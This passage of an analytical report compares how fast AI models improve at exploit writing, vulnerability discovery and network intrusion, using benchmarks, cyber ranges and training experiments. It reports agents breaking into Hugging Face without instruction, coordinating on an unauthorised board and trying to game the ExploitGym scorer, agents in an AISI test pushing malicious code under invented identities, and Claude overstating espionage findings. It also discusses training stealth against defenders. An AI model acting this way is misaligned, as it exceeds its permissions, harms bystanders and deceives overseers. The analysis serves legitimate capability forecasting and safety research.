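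| Mythos Preview | 18 of 41, or 21 with both variants | 157 of 898 | 12 of 12, $35 million |

### Why a crash is a poor reward

Vulnerability discovery can also be checked automatically. A model can submit an input meant to expose a flaw, and a program can run it to see whether the software crashes. This takes as little time and compute as checking an exploit. *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026) explains why training on this check nevertheless teaches a model the wrong thing.

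Most real programs contain several flaws. If every crash earns the same reward, a model does best by finding the easiest flaw repeatedly, and it never learns to look for the others. A trainer could tell the model which function to examine, but that would do most of the searching for it. The trainer also can't reliably build programs with exactly one flaw. DARPA, the American military's research agency, spent $60 million on a hacking contest, and Brumley says half of the contest's hand-made challenges contained vulnerabilities that the designers hadn't known about.

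Brumley proposes instead that the model audit a whole program and submit evidence for every flaw it can find. The grader groups crashes that come from the same flaw, then calculates precision (the share of submissions that establish a real flaw) and recall (the share of the known flaws that the model found). He suggests multiplying the two. Suppose a program has ten known flaws. One model submits ten crashes that all come from the same flaw. Another submits eight inputs, six that cause crashes from different flaws and two that do nothing. A reward of one point per crash gives the first model 10 points and the second 6. If repeats don't count towards precision, multiplying precision by recall gives the first 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the second 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45.

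The audit score is a clear improvement, but recall still depends on the total number of flaws in the program, which nobody knows. Brumley adds each newly confirmed flaw to the list, so the list grows as models improve, but it can never include flaws that every model missed. An exploit grader doesn't have this problem because it only has to check the submitted exploit.

A crash test also misses some flaws. Lee and Brumley found that errors in V8's compilers, which translate JavaScript into machine code, rarely cause a crash because the compiler silently produces wrong code. Logic bugs are even harder to detect this way, because the software keeps running while breaking an unwritten rule about what it should allow, for example by showing one customer another customer's bill. Training a model only on crashes would not reward it for finding such bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose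 bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to look for them and finds that the simplest worked best.

Lee and Brumley prefer fixed tests to AI judges for training as well as for measurement. A fixed test always gives the same submission the same verdict, whereas an AI judge may not, and that variation makes each training update less accurate. *ExploitGym* compared two AI judges with human experts on 58 attempts. One agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56. The second judge's two errors both credited exploits of unrelated flaws, and it was the only judge used for Mythos Preview's attempts. At the same error rate, about five of the 157 successes would be wrongly credited, which is too few to matter.

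Brumley has a commercial interest here, as chief AI and science officer at Bugcrowd, a security company that supplies some partners with up to 10,000 training environments a month. Ten thousand is more than six times the number of tasks in Xiaomi's training run. If many of Bugcrowd's environments use audit scoring, companies are already training models to find vulnerabilities with a much better check than whether a program crashes.

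### False alarms in practice

An AI-generated list of vulnerabilities can be mostly wrong. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by the lead developer of curl, describes one such list. Curl is a data-transfer program with over twenty billion installations. Someone with access to the Mythos model scanned curl's 176,000 lines of code for him and sent a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The security team spent several hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms, and one was an ordinary bug.

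The model had confirmed its findings by rereading the source code. Running the code might not have helped with the three false alarms, because they described real, documented behaviour that the model wrongly thought curl should forbid. The same report listed about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, and the developer found "barely any false positives" among them. The model was good at seeing what the code did but less good at judging what counted as a security problem.

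By contrast, the maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, found no false alarms among 372 vulnerability reports from Anthropic's scanner (pancake, 2026, *Myths in R2Land*). Each report included an input that reproduced the problem, so he could test them all. He gives much of the credit to the software around the model, which builds the program with a detector for memory errors, runs it and verifies each finding. Flaws are easier to find in radare2 than in curl, which experts and automated tools have examined for years. Still, the contrast suggests that false alarms depend on how a team checks its findings as well as on the model. A reproducible memory error may be of no use to an attacker, so a batch without false alarms may still contain many trivial flaws.

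According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), skill at writing exploits reduces false alarms when a model looks for vulnerabilities, because the model can try to exploit each flaw it suspects and drop the ones that don't work. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a program has 10,000 functions, 20 of which contain a flaw. A model flags 16 of the 20, along with 1% of the sound functions, so it makes about 116 reports, of which about one in seven is correct. If it reports only the flaws it can exploit, and it can exploit half of the real ones it finds, the maintainers receive eight reports instead of 116. All eight are correct, but the model leaves out the other eight real flaws it found.

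As models get better at writing exploits, they can confirm more of the real flaws they find, because a working exploit reliably shows that a flaw is real. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits should then improve at more similar rates, at least for flaws that a model can turn into a working attack.

### Which skill grew faster

Epoch AI's June 2026 analysis is the most careful attempt to compare progress in writing exploits and finding vulnerabilities. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. The two models had scored equally on some earlier tests, but Epoch AI explains that several of those tests used an early version of Mythos Preview and others were too easy to show a difference.

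Epoch AI treats Mythos Preview's lead on its index as a result about exploit writing. This is only roughly right, because the index also includes capture-the-flag tasks, simulated networks and a test of defensive work. Much of the lead comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench and AISI's simulated networks. Only ExploitBench and ExploitGym give the model the flaw and test exploitation alone. But Mythos Preview leads by a large margin on both, so exploit writing very probably did improve sharply.

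Epoch AI found no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models. It instead used the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 organisations, which was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview to selected partners, who were also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model. The May count was 3.6 times the 2025 level, so if spending on the search rose by the same factor, each dollar found no more flaws than before. Nobody has published the spending figures needed to check this.

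Earlier models were already good at discovery. In the 8 to 10 months before the Mythos scan, AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, and probably a dozen or more of those were confirmed vulnerabilities. curl's lead developer saw no sign that Mythos found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had, though he recognises that the test was harder for Mythos because those tools had already removed the easier bugs. Exploit writing may have improved faster than discovery partly because it started from a lower level, since Opus 4.6 could hardly write exploits at all.

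The percentage of known flaws that a model can exploit depends heavily on the benchmark, so it means little without the test conditions. With defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 V8 flaws in ExploitBench (44%) but only 17 of the 185 V8 flaws in ExploitGym (9%). ExploitBench uses flaws that experts believe to be exploitable, gives the model the fix and counts the best of three attempts. ExploitGym's main test allows a single attempt, and its designers told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of its flaws can lead to code execution even with defences off.

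The ranking of models is more reliable. Mythos Preview comes first on all three benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 comes second on the two that report a score for it. Anthropic ran the tests of Mythos Preview, its own model, but Lee and Brumley checked the ExploitBench results and transcripts.

It is harder to estimate how fast models are improving at writing exploits. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 scored 15 and Mythos Preview scored 157, but Opus 4.7, which is newer than Opus 4.6, scored 7, partly because it often classified a flaw as unexploitable early on. This looks more like a jump by one model than a steady trend, and no benchmark for finding vulnerabilities covers the same models for comparison.

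SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* describes a later Anthropic evaluation, from July 2026, that measured both skills on the same software. Opus 5 nearly matched the stronger Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but was well behind at exploiting them, so the two skills evidently don't always improve together. Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks and that the gains came from general improvement. If so, the result counts somewhat against the idea that finding vulnerabilities should lag because success is harder to check. Finding flaws may depend mostly on understanding code, which models can learn from ordinary programming tasks with good checks.

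Discovery has continued to improve since then. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes an unreleased model that found and exploited critical flaws in browsers and operating systems. Kovacs's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) reports better vulnerability discovery in the November model.

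The evidence slightly favours the second prediction for this pair. The jump in exploit writing in spring 2026 is well documented, but a similar jump in discovery could have gone unnoticed because there was no test for it. A fair comparison would give successive models the same budget to search the same unfamiliar code, then pay experts to confirm every report. Confirming the reports would be slow and expensive, which is also why discovery is harder to train.

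## Intrusion into live and defended networks

An exploit gives an attacker control of one program. To spy on a company or hold it to ransom, the attacker usually has to get from that program to other machines, find the valuable data and avoid being noticed. The second prediction implies that AI improves more slowly at these steps than at writing exploits, because an attacker gets few attempts on a real network and may be unable to repeat a failed one.

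### Mistakes that end the search

An attacker can perfect an exploit on a private copy of the software, but Heelan lists four tasks that need at least some searching on the victim's network: getting in, moving between machines, keeping access and copying out data. Detection there can end the operation.

Suppose that each action has a 2% chance of exposing the agent. An attack of 32 actions then goes unnoticed with probability 0.98³², or 52%. If the agent needs three tries at each step, it takes 96 actions and goes unnoticed only 14% of the time. On a private copy of the network, the extra tries would only have used more tokens. The example assumes that one alarm ends the attack, which is too strict because busy security teams miss or ignore many alarms. Even so, trial and error is much less useful to an agent when each try can expose it.

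Success is also harder to check in one respect. An agent can easily tell whether it controls a machine, but not whether anyone has noticed, because defenders may watch an intruder for days before they act. A trainer who sees only the agent's side of the attack could therefore reward access but not stealth.

Heelan says his exploit experiment provides less information about these tasks. He would still find it odd if models could automate programming and the running of computer systems but not this kind of hacking.

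### Networks that nobody defends

AISI's cyber ranges provide the most consistent public measurements of multi-step intrusion. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In both, the agent starts with access to the network.

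The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. The model averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, where it got stuck in the ordinary office systems rather than the industrial ones. AISI later tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 completions of The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

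Neither range had active defenders or penalties for setting off alarms, so both lacked the feature that Heelan says distinguishes live intrusion. A model could search them much as it searches a private copy of a program, but with more steps. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

### A hardened network

AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, is a much harder target. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberate route through it. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a fictional research company with separate corporate, management and research domains. AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The agent was told only to gain administrative control of the research domain.

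GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. A model with a true success rate below 78% would do that less than one time in twenty. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in Constantin's headline is the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run. Both models formed and tested hypotheses about the systems and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its ranges before.

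| Range | Route left by designers | Defences | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Yes | No active defenders | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, newer version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Yes | No active defenders | Newer Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | No | Automated protection, no security team | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

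The price of an attempt matters as much as the success rate. At $168 each, $1 million buys about 6,000 attempts, compared with the 40 assumed for a live network. If each round takes 15.4 hours, 46 can be run one after another in a month. By these figures, which exclude the cost of running the simulated network, practising on a hardened range is much closer to practising exploit writing than to practising live intrusion.

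Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, software that watches each machine for malicious activity. But nobody was monitoring the network or responding to incidents, so the results can't show whether the models would have evaded a security team. Some Windows protections were also off for technical reasons, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will separately test attacks that start outside the network and attacks that start from a foothold inside it. The network was small and had no cloud services, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search.

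Another reason automated protection is a weaker obstacle than a human team is that an attacker can often obtain the same product and test against it in private, solving part of the live problem offline. A security team's judgement is much harder to copy and rehearse against. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of web attacks and movement through company-like networks, found that AI systems could already alter their attack programs to get past the defences on a machine.

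### Networks that respond

Active defenders greatly reduced attackers' success in the one set of results that directly compares defended and undefended networks. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers on simulated networks, first without opposition and then against AI defenders. The attackers succeeded 41% to 100% of the time on the undefended networks and 0% to 55% of the time on the defended ones. In a military scenario, a defender running on Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a company scenario, the same model tripled the time the attacker needed and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%, but didn't keep the attacker out.

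The paper identifies monitoring equipment as the critical variable in these contests, which makes sense because defenders can only respond to attacks they detect. But the best attacker in the tests, Opus 4.6, completed only half the steps of The Last Ones on average. The Astra models might do much better against the same defenders, and stronger models could also improve the defence.

Developers can also use a defended range to train stealth. The range can be reset like any other simulation, and its records show whether the attack raised an alarm, which the attacker alone can't know. An index from the consultancy Booz Allen already uses similar records (network traffic, machine logs and intrusion-detection data) to judge how far a model advances through a live test environment. If a developer rewarded agents for reaching the target without raising an alarm, evasion would be nearly as easy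 to check as access. It is unclear how much of that skill would work against people who don't behave like the simulated defenders.

### Attacks on real targets

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. It estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes reported login details that didn't work, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An agent can check a password by trying it, but on a live network someone might notice each failed login. Heelan concludes from the campaign only that organisations are trying to make such attacks work.

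AISI saw similarly conspicuous behaviour when it let models probe the cloud systems it uses for its own research. The models found real configuration mistakes, but AISI's more advanced monitoring flagged unexpected traffic and the models' repeated attempts to assume credentials. The methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive results.

The intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, involved far less human direction. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking tasks with some of their refusals reduced. The agents got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers without being told to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on a message board they had no permission to use. About 1,200 agents used the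 board and roughly 700 attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The agents were trying to beat the test. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter account of the investigation, says they found a universal way to cheat on *ExploitGym* within four hours and then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. They were attacking the automatic check that makes exploit writing easy to train.

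The Hugging Face incident is the strongest public evidence that agents can break into a real company without human guidance, but it is less useful for estimating what an ordinary attacker could do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that an internal research prototype, not intended for release, primarily drove the incident. Hundreds of agents also worked on the same target, so removing one would not have ended the search, whereas removing the lone intruder in Heelan's account would. The agents gained access before Hugging Face stopped them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that Hugging Face used its own AI to find and stop the activity before OpenAI got in touch.

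AISI's *Incident Report* describes a second accident, which occurred during 122 runs of a hacking challenge in July 2026. Agents had open internet access, and in 10 of the runs they took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused the code.

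AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when unusual traffic left a test system. The team stopped every run within an hour. Three days is a long time for an agent to go unnoticed at an institution that specialises in testing dangerous models, although AISI had no system designed to monitor the evaluation in real time.

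The incident also made realistic testing harder. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with tighter control of internet access. Zero Energy had no internet connection. The most informative tests of live intrusion are also the most likely to harm bystanders, so evidence on live intrusion will probably remain more limited than evidence on exploits.

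Attacks by criminals and states are also hard to count. Vakulov (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Accelerating Cyberattacks. Is Your Defense Ready?* that autonomous agents are shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in attacks. But public reports omit intrusions that nobody noticed, and few victims announce failed attempts. The reports can show that an attack is possible, but we can't use them to calculate a success rate to compare with the exploit benchmarks.

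### Whether intrusion lags behind exploit writing

The spring 2026 results do not clearly support the second prediction. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, successes on *ExploitGym* rose tenfold, while the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose by 38%. But Opus 4.6 already completed half of the 32 steps on average, so that average could at most double. Complete solutions also rose sharply, from none to 3 in 10. On these figures, the same model improved at both skills at about the same time, and there is no common unit for comparing the two gains.

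The results on Zero Energy, a hardened network with no planted route, count against a simple version of the prediction. If intrusion itself were hard to learn, models should have been slow to improve at attacking such networks, yet both Astra models solved this one reliably, for a few hundred dollars each time. This is consistent with the verifier's law if simulated networks provide enough cheap, checkable practice, or if skill in programming and exploit writing carries over to intrusion. OpenAI has not published enough about the models' training to distinguish between these explanations.

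A lag is more plausible where defenders are monitoring the network. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, AI defenders sharply reduced attackers' success, and at both Hugging Face and AISI, detection ended the activity. These results support Heelan's distinction, but they concern the level of skill, not its growth. To measure growth, evaluators would have to run successive models against the same active defence, which AISI's planned ranges with monitoring and real-time response would allow.

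Heelan proposes using site reliability engineering, the job of keeping a company's live systems running, as an indirect indicator of whether AI can automate intrusion. Like intruders, these engineers can't search freely, because some mistakes, such as deleting the production database, are final. He argues that if companies successfully sell agents that do this job with general-purpose models, the same models can probably automate much of an intruder's work. As of January 2026, he knew of no company that had automated the job entirely.

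Products for parts of the job existed by then. Microsoft had announced an agent for it in May 2025 and Amazon had announced one in December, but at launch both agents mainly diagnosed faults and proposed repairs for people to approve. They fell well short of Heelan's test, which is about full automation.

Even so, slow progress on the indicator would be little comfort. An administrator's job is easier than an intruder's, because an administrator has permission, can ask colleagues for help and doesn't need to hide. But a company needs far more reliability than an attacker does, and would soon stop using an agent that ruined one system in ten. If an attacker's agent succeeds against only one target in ten, trying 30 targets gives the attacker a 96% chance of getting into at least one.

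## Hacking skill as a by-product of general coding training

Repairing a program and attacking it take many of the same skills, and developers train models heavily on repair because it is useful and easy to check. If those skills transfer, a model's hacking ability can grow quickly even if its developer never rewards it for a working exploit.

### What Anthropic said about Mythos Preview

The best-known claim of this kind concerns Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic announced the model in April, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company had not explicitly trained it to find and exploit vulnerabilities. They attributed these skills to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They added that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

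Anthropic, unlike outsiders, knows what went into the training, so the statement is good evidence of what the company was aiming for. But the word "explicitly" means the statement could be true even if the training mix included tasks on patching flaws, writing secure code or even solving capture-the-flag exercises, as long as no one set out to produce browser exploits. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* went further than Anthropic had, claiming that the company didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all. A claim about what caused the hacking skill would need a comparison between Mythos Preview and a copy trained without security-related tasks, which Anthropic hasn't published.

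The distinction matters because Anthropic had already trained an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on security. A small team improved that model's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities and to test simulated security systems for weaknesses. The team deliberately avoided work that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation. If Anthropic reused those tasks for Mythos Preview, the model would have practised a good part of an attacker's job and the April statement would still be true. Anthropic hasn't said whether it reused them.

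### Skills that repair and attack share

Mythos Preview typically looked for flaws in nearly the same way that a programmer fixes a bug. When Carlini and colleagues asked it to find a flaw, it would read the code, guess where a flaw might be and run the program to test the guess, adding debugging code or using a debugger where that helped. It repeated these steps until it could either demonstrate a flaw or report that it had found none.

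| Skill | Use in repair | Use in attack | How ordinary coding rewards train it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Find the cause of a fault | Find an assumption that an input can break | Changes to an unfamiliar program rarely pass its tests unless the model understands it |
| Testing hypotheses | Reproduce the fault | Confirm a suspected flaw | The grading tests are hidden, so the model has to devise its own |
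| Using debuggers | See why the program fails | See what an attacker could control | The model works in an environment where it can run programs and tools |
| Recovering from errors | Try another fix | Try another route | Only the final state counts, so a failed try costs little |
| Sustaining long plans | Meet every requirement | Combine several flaws in one exploit | Long tasks earn full reward only when the whole job is done |

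Some evidence supports the last column. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model, on 1,700 coding tasks with hidden checks. The reward was the share of requested behaviour that worked, but it fell to zero if the model broke anything that had worked before. After training, the model improved on all six outside benchmarks. Its score on a test of difficult command-line work rose from 67.4% to 82.0%, and it completed five of 20 very long software-building tasks, up from one.

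Mehta and colleagues also read attempts at tasks that the model could solve only after the training. Before the training, the model usually had the knowledge the tasks required. On one benchmark, its median failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. It failed for reasons such as leaving out a requirement or testing only the cases its code already handled. After the training, it looked for cases its code might get wrong. One task asked for a decompressor but supplied no reference program to check it against, so the model first wrote a compressor and used it to make test files. The researchers conclude that "a way of finishing work" had transferred, rather than knowledge of any particular field.

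Looking for an input that breaks your own program is similar to looking for one that breaks someone else's, but the study didn't test exploit writing. Some of its benchmarks include security tasks, but the overall scores don't show performance on those tasks separately. All three researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

Better habits could also explain why hacking skill seems to arrive suddenly. Suppose an exploit requires 20 steps to all succeed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the exploit 1.2% of the time, and one that gets each step right 94% of the time completes it 29% of the time. If the first model notices each failure and can retry the step once, it completes the exploit 44% of the time. Real steps differ in difficulty, and some mistakes can't be undone, but this calculation shows how Opus 4.6 could be good at finding and fixing flaws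 yet turn Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

### Evidence for transfer

The nearly equal growth of hacking and software horizons is weak evidence of transfer from coding to hacking, because direct training on both would also produce it. The breadth of Mythos Preview's improvement is somewhat better evidence. Adaptive Security's *Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model scored 93.9% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6, and 97.6% on the 2026 American mathematics olympiad, compared with 42.3%. Adding security tasks to the training mix probably wouldn't have improved its mathematics that much. But a larger model or a longer training run could raise general skill and also get more out of any security tasks in the mix.

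Claude Opus 5 is a better test case, because it improved at hacking even though Anthropic deliberately left cyber tasks out of its training. Anthropic had also left them out for Opus 4.8, according to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. The gains were uneven. Quartz (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on open-source projects, Opus 5 found vulnerabilities 79.4% of the time, against 80% for the stronger Mythos 5, but produced only 4 full exploits to Mythos 5's 13. On the Firefox test, the security company MindFort gives the rate of full exploits as 52.4% for Opus 5 and 88.4% for Mythos 5. Opus 4.6 had succeeded at most about 1% of the time on Anthropic's original version of that test. If the two versions are comparable, Opus 5 was far better than Opus 4.6 at this task without deliberate training on cyber tasks.

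Opus 5 may have had some indirect practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists text generated by other models among the training data, and if one of those models was a capable hacker, Opus 5 could have learned some of its skill from that text. The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is also hard to interpret. Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with extra safeguards (Anthropic, 2026). Mythos 5 may therefore be the bigger model, and a bigger model might write better exploits for reasons unrelated to security training.

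Skills can evidently transfer between tasks that differ more than repairing software and attacking it. Mehta and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which they trained a model on long office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. The model's score on a software repair test rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

### Evidence for targeted training

Some developers train their models on security, as Xiaomi did, and others build dedicated security models. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes one such family, CyberPal 2.0, and reports that specialisation substantially improved its security skills.

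*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) claims that ordinary code training "fails to transfer effectively" to security. This would be a serious objection if it came from an experiment, but the paper makes the claim while explaining why its own security environment is needed. The paper also dates from August 2025, before any of the models discussed here. This matters because, if exploits depend on long chains of steps, a weak model could gain considerable general skill and still barely improve at hacking.

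Meta's Code World Model is a more concrete counterexample. It was built for coding, but the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) shows it performing comparably to or below other open models on hacking tasks. If coding skill automatically produced hacking skill, one would expect it to do better. But the comparison models were trained differently, and Meta's testers thought safety training might have affected behaviour in the tests. They had not yet tried malicious fine-tuning, which could reveal skill that an ordinary test misses.

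Claude Opus 4.7 shows that a developer can separate coding skill from hacking skill, at least somewhat. ITPro quotes Anthropic as saying it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training. The Decoder describes a big leap in coding, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged the model's hacking skill similar to that of Opus 4.6. This is evidence that hacking skill doesn't automatically rise with coding skill, but it also suggests that Anthropic expected it to rise without intervention. The reduction was uneven, since Opus 4.7 was the only model apart from Mythos Preview to exploit one of the 12 contracts in the smart-contract tests by Cheng and colleagues.

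General training probably explains most of the recent improvement in finding flaws. The case is weaker for exploit writing, because Opus 5 lagged at that step and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the Mythos models were trained on security tasks.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

A developer could settle much of this by comparing four copies of one model. The first gets no further training. The second trains on coding tasks from which reviewers have removed everything to do with security. The third gets the same amount of training, but security tasks replace 4% of the coding tasks. The fourth trains on something unrelated, such as office work, to show how much of any gain comes from training in general. Testers then switch off refusals and give all four the same budget to find and exploit flaws that became public after the training data ended.

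Suppose the untrained copy exploits 5% of the flaws, the coding copy 25% and the copy with security tasks 30%. Coding training alone accounts for (25 − 5)/(30 − 5), or 80%, of the gain. If the coding copy reached only 10%, the share would be 20% and targeted training would explain most of the improvement. The developer should repeat the test with a much stronger model, since transfer may be barely detectable until a model can complete many steps in sequence.

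Nobody seems to have published this experiment. The Surge AI study is the closest from 2025 and 2026, because on most of its benchmarks the researchers tested the same model with and without the extra training under the same conditions. It has no group trained on security tasks and no test of exploits, so it can't show how much hacking skill comes from general coding training and how much from security training.

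### Forecasting from harmless relatives

If skills transfer strongly between tasks, a harmful skill can grow fast even though nobody has built a verifier for the harmful task. Forecasters then have to consider which harmless tasks use the same skills, how easy those are to check and how much of the harmful task they cover, as well as how easily someone could check success at the harmful task itself. In that case, coding scores give early warning of hacking ability but are a poor guide to its timing, because a moderate rise in reliability can take a long exploit from nearly impossible to routine.

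The same general improvement in AI can matter much more in one field than in another, and hacking is an extreme case because almost all of it is work on a computer. A hypothetical laboratory project needs 30 days at a computer and 70 at the bench. If AI made the computer work instantaneous, the project would still take 70 days, so it would run about 1.4 times as fast. A hypothetical hacking project with 95 days of computer work in every 100 would run 20 times as fast.

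Biology does benefit from coding training. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 on every one of Anthropic's life-science evaluations, by 10.2 percentage points on organic chemistry and 7.7 on predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. Existing measurements can supply the answers to questions like these, so a model's success on them can be checked. On some automated tests of dangerous chemical and biological skill, Opus 5 scored slightly above Mythos 5, though Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was the stronger model. But Anthropic still saw important limitations in Opus 5's performance on long, autonomous research tasks, where it expects the most substantial biological risk. Coding practice may help with planning and analysis in those tasks, but it can't teach a model what a failing cell culture looks like unless someone supplies the observations.

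Persuasion has fewer related tasks whose success can be checked, because no answer key shows whether an explanation convinced someone. General training should make models better at the ordinary office and software work involved in running an influence campaign, without making any single message more convincing. By July 2026, this transfer had not been enough for a model to run a campaign by itself. In Anthropic's tests, a version of Opus 5 without safeguards remained well below that level.

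### Leaving out harmful tasks

Coding skills transfer to hacking, which limits what a developer gains by leaving harmful tasks out of training. The model still practises most of the component skills, and it has already learned about security from its pretraining text. Harmful tasks are also hard to separate from harmless ones. Fixing a memory error is routine maintenance, but it also teaches a model how memory errors arise. Removing every task of that kind would make the model worse at repairing software, including fixing security flaws.

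If leaving out security tasks divides a model's hacking horizon by *r*, and horizons double every *D* months, the omission delays the model's hacking ability by *D* × log₂*r* months. At 4.7 months per doubling, cutting the horizon by a third gives a delay of 2.7 months, cutting it by half gives 4.7 months, and cutting it to a quarter gives 9.4 months. The formula assumes that the omission lowers the level of skill but doesn't change its growth rate, which nobody has tested.

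However, an average over all hacking tasks could understate the benefit of leaving exploit tasks out of training if doing so mainly limits the most dangerous step, exploiting flaws. Opus 5 fell short of Mythos 5 at that step, and Anthropic later found that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all cyber evaluations. If the lack of practice caused Opus 5's shortfall in exploiting flaws, leaving out exploit tasks is worth doing even though the model will still learn to find them.

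## Specialising open-weight models with automatic rewards

If a developer leaves security tasks out of an open-weight model's training, outsiders can still download the model and train it on them. They start with skills the developer paid for, and can train the model further on any task where success can be checked automatically. The third prediction is that this targeted training improves a model most on tasks where success is easy to check. If so, a group that trains a downloaded model should gain more in hacking than in biology.

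### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods to make the model as capable as possible in hacking and in biology, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch, but had technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of $1 million or more.

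For hacking, the model practised on 264 capture-the-flag tasks, and the researchers then tested it on professional-level tasks it hadn't seen. Its score rose by less than the margin of error. They tried several other ways to raise its score, but none added more than four percentage points. Every model they tested, including OpenAI's stronger o3, failed on five simulated networks unless it received hints. Four of those networks were rated easy.

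Repeated attempts looked more promising than training, at least offline. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated from their results that 367 attempts per task would be enough to solve 75% of the professional tasks, but making that many attempts is realistic only on a private copy of the target.

In biology, training raised scores substantially on many of the tests. Most of the gain came from web browsing and from the removal of the model's refusals during training. On one test of long written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained model beat the expert baseline. The trained model still scored below experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had prepared training data for that skill.

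Biology improved more than hacking, even though success in hacking is easier to check and less ambiguous, which is the opposite of the simple prediction. But compliance only reveals skill that a model already has, and browsing lets it look things up, so neither shows that the model learned much biology from being graded. Neither could help much in hacking, because the original model never refused the hacking tests and browsing helped the trained model make progress on a task only 4% of the time.

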